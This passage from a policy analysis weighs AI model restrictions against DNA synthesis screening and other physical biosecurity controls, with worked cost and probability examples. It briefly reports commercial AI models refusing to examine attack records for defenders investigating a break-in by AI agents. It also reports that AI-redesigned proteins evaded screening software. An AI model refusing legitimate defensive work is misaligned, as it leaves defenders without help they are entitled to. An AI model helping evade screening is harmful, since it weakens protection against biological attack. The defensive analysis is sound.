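| 6 | An open-weight model reaches the same level | Anyone with enough chips, or with a host that does not check |
| 12 | A smaller copy runs on one chip | Anyone with a good computer |

Suppose also that the help would add $1 billion a year to the expected harm if everyone could get it, and that the order prevents 90% of this while no alternative exists. Over six months, the order prevents $450 million of expected harm. If it costs legitimate researchers $20 million a month, the net gain is $330 million. Keeping the order for a full year adds another $120 million in costs. If attackers switch to the open-weight model, the extra six months prevent no further harm, and the net gain falls to $210 million.

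The rival matters even more than the open-weight model. If the order applies to only one company, attackers can switch to the rival after two months, and the harm avoided falls to $150 million, barely more than six months of research costs. This is a strong argument for a rule that covers every developer at the same level of ability, rather than orders like those of June 2026, which covered one product at a time.

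Commey also considers whom the restriction delays. A state that can steal a model, copy it or build its own may lose very little time. In his mathematical model, someone who needs three months on average to find a substitute has about a 2% chance of still lacking one after a year, so releasing the restricted model then would give them almost nothing new. A person with no money or contacts might still lack one. A restriction therefore works mainly against attackers with fewer resources, who in biology also have the most to learn.

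Restricting models can also delay defenders. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents when commercial models refused to examine the attack records. Its staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. Commey argues that if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model can help the attackers. This applies less to biology, where few organisations can develop a vaccine, than to software, where thousands of maintainers can each repair their own code. But scientists who screen sequences for hazards have met the same kind of refusal.

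Commey also calculates the chance that selected defenders will put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the restriction ends:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the restriction in years, and μ and λ are one divided by the average number of years that defenders and attackers need, respectively. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a year's restriction gives defenders an 11% chance, and making it longer hardly helps. If defenders need three months and attackers a year, the chance is 79%. The formula simplifies by assuming that each side's chance of succeeding at any moment stays constant over time. It still suggests that a short head start helps much more with updating the software that checks DNA orders than with developing a vaccine.

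Before a government imposes a restriction, it should therefore decide what it wants to finish while the restriction is in force. It could tie the expiry date to that task and review the restriction whenever a comparable open-weight model appears.

### Favouring hosted models and staged release

Governments can also try to influence which paradigm developers choose. Many biological models come from universities that depend on public money, so a funder could offer free hosting and computing power to teams that keep a hazardous model on a monitored server. These teams would still publish their methods and results, and other scientists would submit sequences and receive predictions. The server would provide a point at which somebody can check users and stop misuse, which most biological models lack.

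*BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models respond to biological requests of differing risk, finds that most policies assume a model is either public or private, and recommends several levels of access instead. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, suggests keeping the abilities most open to misuse out of widely available models while letting accredited researchers use some of them. It would bar models from helping anyone, including those researchers, evade DNA screening.

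Hosting models instead of releasing them would limit open science. Researchers could not examine a hosted model's parameters, adapt it freely or be sure it would still exist when someone wanted to repeat their experiment. Some would have to send unpublished sequences to a server run by a competitor or a foreign government. Laboratories with poor internet connections or no accreditation would lose most. Chan and colleagues warn that work on diagnostics and vaccines could suffer too.

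A funder could reduce these losses by storing a copy of each hosted model with a trusted archive, letting approved teams run their own experiments on it there, and guaranteeing access for a fixed number of years. It could also apply the policy only to the minority of advanced tools with high potential for misuse.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models strengthen defence and let outsiders find flaws. Their examples fit cybersecurity better than biology. Commercial interests influence both sides of this debate. Commey points out that hosting a model protects its developer's subscription revenue, while releasing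 the weights can attract customers to the developer's other products and leave outsiders to bear the harm from misuse.

Staged release is a compromise in which a developer first gives access to a few users, then publishes the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published its largest version 264 days later. More recent releases have been faster. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for 11 days before publishing the weights, which is too little time for a laboratory trial. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models were downloadable the day they were announced.

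OpenAI could delay releasing a model for nine months in 2019 partly because it had few competitors. If a developer waited that long now, several rivals might surpass its model before it was released, so a voluntary delay is hard to sustain. A common rule would make competitors wait too, but developers abroad could ignore it.

Commey recommends that each release stage end when defenders have completed a specific task, not on a fixed date. For a biological model, the conditions might include an independent test of how easily someone could retrain it on hazardous data. A trial period without misuse would be weak evidence of safety, because a serious attacker would have good reason to wait until the model could be downloaded. If the test showed that retraining was easy, the developer could keep the model on its own servers instead of releasing it for download.

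## Controls on DNA orders and laboratories

Even with excellent advice from an AI model, an attacker still needs physical materials. Some sceptics conclude that governments should monitor those materials and leave AI developers alone. Much of this argument is sound. A check on a DNA order works the same way whether the customer got the design from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. This means it can catch people who use open-weight models, which developers cannot monitor, and people who never used AI.

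The argument is weaker if AI also helps people get past the physical checks. In an October interview with RAND (2026), Steph Guerra called this one of three main risks from combining AI with biology. The other two are using AI to acquire biological weapons and using it to design weapons that do not exist in nature.

### From order to delivery

Laboratories have used synthetic DNA for decades. A researcher sends a sequence to a supplier, usually online, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Synthesis screening means checking what the customer has ordered and who the customer is. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers like his own company compare each order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and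 the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Suppose a company orders part of a toxin gene and the software flags it. A reviewer might approve the order after finding that the company develops antivenoms and that the delivery address is its registered laboratory. If the same order came from a month-old company at a residential address, the supplier should refuse it and perhaps report it to the police. Suppliers also keep records so that investigators can later re-examine orders that seemed harmless at the time. The customer check resembles the one for users of AI models, but a DNA supplier has the advantage of knowing exactly what it is sending and where.

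Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol. Gammack calls this arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. Gammack's company would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on its competitors, but his point about the weakest supplier still holds, because an attacker needs only one supplier with poor screening.

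The share of suppliers that screen can be a misleading measure of safety. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security. The goals include getting more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those could recognise a dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of choosing one that could catch it. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would order from one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

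### AI-redesigned proteins

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different, possibly without losing its function. A Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested whether screening software would catch such redesigned sequences. The team used open-source AI tools for protein design, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that some of the redesigned sequences could evade the software. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared.

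The researchers tested the designs only on computers and did not show that any would be dangerous. A redesigned toxin may get past the software because it has changed too much to work. The study therefore found a real gap in the software but did not measure how much that gap raised the likelihood of an attack. A supplier that vets its customers would also have another chance to stop such an order.

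Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, was not convinced the fix would be enough. He and his colleagues ask whether it is easier to design a new harmful function with AI or to detect one. Nobody has answered that question. The fix also protects only suppliers that install it. Monrad and colleagues write that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless those protocols are updated further. They also say that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because laboratory techniques have advanced. Sentinel Bio has championed screening for years, so its warning is more credible. It now supports work on shorter sequences and better algorithms.

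One response is to judge sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that an American standard was due to make this change on 13 October, although the government had not issued the promised guidance. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough once novel organisms are easy to design, though it says such design is considerably beyond today's most advanced AI. Function is the better test in principle, but a supplier would have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, and nobody can yet do this reliably from the sequence, as Feldman and colleagues point out in their proposal for vetting scientists.

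### The American policy of November 2026

The US government first published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An April 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace that framework. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA).

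Two sources summarise the main duties. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and CITI Program, a provider of research training, published *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

| Who | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from approved "Adherent Suppliers" |
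| Suppliers | Send orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) to a verified screener, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
| Makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA inside a laboratory | Build machines that refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and verify and test the screeners |
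| Department of Health and Human Services, with the Department of Agriculture | Publish the list of approved suppliers |

Anyone who violates the policy can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Compliance also falls under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so the policy creates the same temptation to hide mistakes as the vouching scheme for model users does.

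The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on *Science*'s coverage, describes it as the shift from voluntary to compulsory screening. This slightly overstates the change, because the 2024 framework already attached conditions to federal money. The larger change is that a government body will test screeners, whereas the old system relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. Endy calls this real progress.

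The policy's biggest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy directly binds few of the people it is meant to stop. It can still affect them indirectly, because a supplier that builds a verified system for its university customers might use it for all its customers. But nothing requires this, and NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for such a system. The public list of approved suppliers also undermines Sentinel Bio's aim of keeping attackers uncertain, since anyone can see which suppliers are missing.

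Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use. Enforcement is uncertain, because NIST has much to do in a short time and its duties depend on funding it may not receive. A future administration could also rewrite the policy.

Legislation could close the largest gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, and would create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. The House has a separate bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by 12 November, when NTI called for a combined version early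 in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. NTI wants the law to cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the buyer is. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Support for such a law is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. AI companies have an interest in sharing responsibility for biological misuse with another industry. The DNA makers' support is more persuasive because they would have to do the screening, though they could also benefit from a law that binds their cheaper rivals.

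An American law would not bind a foreign supplier that sold nothing in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that making screening a condition of access to the American market could spread the practice abroad without a treaty, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The market requirement should work on suppliers that want American customers, but it gives other suppliers no reason to start screening, and an attacker could look for one of them.

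### Automated laboratories and other control points

Screening also misses attackers who do not order DNA. Gronvall points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without building it from scratch, and an insider may already have access to a pathogen. Sentinel Bio has therefore started a programme on other parts of the supply chain, beginning with automated laboratories and contract research organisations, which run experiments for clients. The programme also covers live pathogens and plasmids, the small loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes.

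In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments from written instructions, which may come from a distant customer or an AI model. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a standard protein and cut the cost of ingredients by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and improving a well-understood reaction is much easier than developing a weapon.

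The experiment still matters for physical controls because robots supply some of the hands-on skill that novices lack. If automated laboratories became cheap and accepted anyone's instructions, an important barrier to making a weapon would shrink. They could also become a good place to catch misuse, because the operator can identify customers, see what they want to make and stop an experiment halfway, much as a developer can cut off a hosted model. Operators could take on duties like those of DNA suppliers, checking each customer's identity and purpose, asking what biological material an experiment involves, and having a person review unusual requests.

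Checks on the experiments that customers order from robotic laboratories would have the same weakness as a classifier that sees only part of a project, because growing cells or measuring a protein is routine work in almost any laboratory. Operators could reduce this problem by reviewing all of a customer's experiments together, but that would not help with a company or government that owned its own robots.

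Some older physical controls also have large gaps. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it, and that unlicensed laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident. The known cases don't show how many such laboratories went undiscovered. These gaps suggest that a government relying on physical controls instead of model safeguards would first have to spend a good deal to make those controls work.

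### RAND's nine mitigations

RAND (2026) published a strategy in August that combines controls on models with controls on materials. Guerra and her colleagues examined what different kinds of attacker can do at each step from the first idea to weaponisation, and where a safeguard could slow them down. They focused on disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths.

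Three of the nine mitigations restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example through safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems. Another expands the screening of biological precursors, the materials that go into a weapon, and of the customers who order them. Two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring how AI models are used in real time and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. The remaining three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks.

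RAND concludes that these measures suit different attackers. Limits on information and materials might stop a person with little money or expertise. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, technologically sophisticated or well-resourced groups, such as states, may be immune to such limits. Governments therefore have to deter them by making an attack seem costlier and less likely to succeed.

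This division of labour is more convincing than relying on models or materials alone, but its deterrence half is underdeveloped in practice. A state has less to fear if it expects to escape blame, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, featured in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, warns that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who was responsible for a biological attack. The commission also warns that AI could help design agents that escape existing methods of attribution. Rapid response, which Sherwood Randall also counts as a deterrent, works even if nobody identifies the attacker.

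RAND proposes that AI companies, DNA suppliers and other vendors all share warning signs through a central system that could combine their reports. Such a system would need the same protections for innocent scientists that shared lists of suspected users need.

The strategy relies on expert judgement about how much each measure would slow an attacker, and nobody has tested the whole system. RAND cautions that some safeguards will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, so there may be time to build the safeguards.

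### Two barriers

The benefit of adding a second safeguard depends on whether it fails against the same attempts as the first. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attempts to make a weapon, DNA screening on its own would stop 80% and a model's safeguards on their own would stop 70%. If their failures are independent, 200 attempts get past the screening, and 30% of those, or 60, also get past the model's safeguards. But if every attempt that gets past the screening also gets past the safeguards, 200 get through, the same number as with screening alone.

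| DNA screening stops | Relationship between failures | Attempts that pass screening alone | Attempts that pass both | Extra attempts the model's safeguards stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Independent | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 80% | The same attempts defeat both | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 95% | Independent | 50 | 15 | 35 |

Without any DNA screening, the model's safeguards would have stopped 700 attempts. Good physical controls can therefore greatly reduce the added benefit of controls on models. This is the strongest support for the sceptics' position. It also gives governments a reason, as screening improves, to loosen the model restrictions that most burden ordinary research.

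But the benefit of the model's safeguards could also be larger than in the table, because a model might help a person get past DNA screening. If such help reduced the share of attempts that screening stops from 80% to 60%, 400 attempts would succeed without safeguards on the model. With safeguards, 300 attempts would get the model's help, and 120 of those would pass screening. The safeguards would prevent 280 successes, twice as many as in the independent case.

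Real attackers probably fall between these cases. A novice who gets past a model's filter may still fail a DNA supplier's customer check, so the two barriers work well together. A state could get past both, since it may have its own model, its own DNA synthesisers and scientists with genuine credentials. An insider who already has a pathogen does not need to order its DNA, so model safeguards might help more than screening, though someone that skilled may not need the model either.

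A government with strong physical controls could keep its direct controls on models narrow. Blocking help with evading DNA screening would be worth keeping, because it protects the physical barrier and few researchers need such help. Companies that test screening software are an exception and would need vetted access. Information from one kind of control could also be used in the other. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends checking metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis, which could let a supplier see how a customer produced a design as well as the design itself.

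Physical controls are not yet strong enough to justify relaxing model restrictions much. The American policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and even then it will not bind private buyers. A government could loosen model restrictions only if there is evidence that screening works, such as a law covering all suppliers and repeated tests in which nearly all of them catch dangerous orders. Because restrictions on open-weight models are so easy to remove, the government has reason to improve screening whatever it decides about hosted models.
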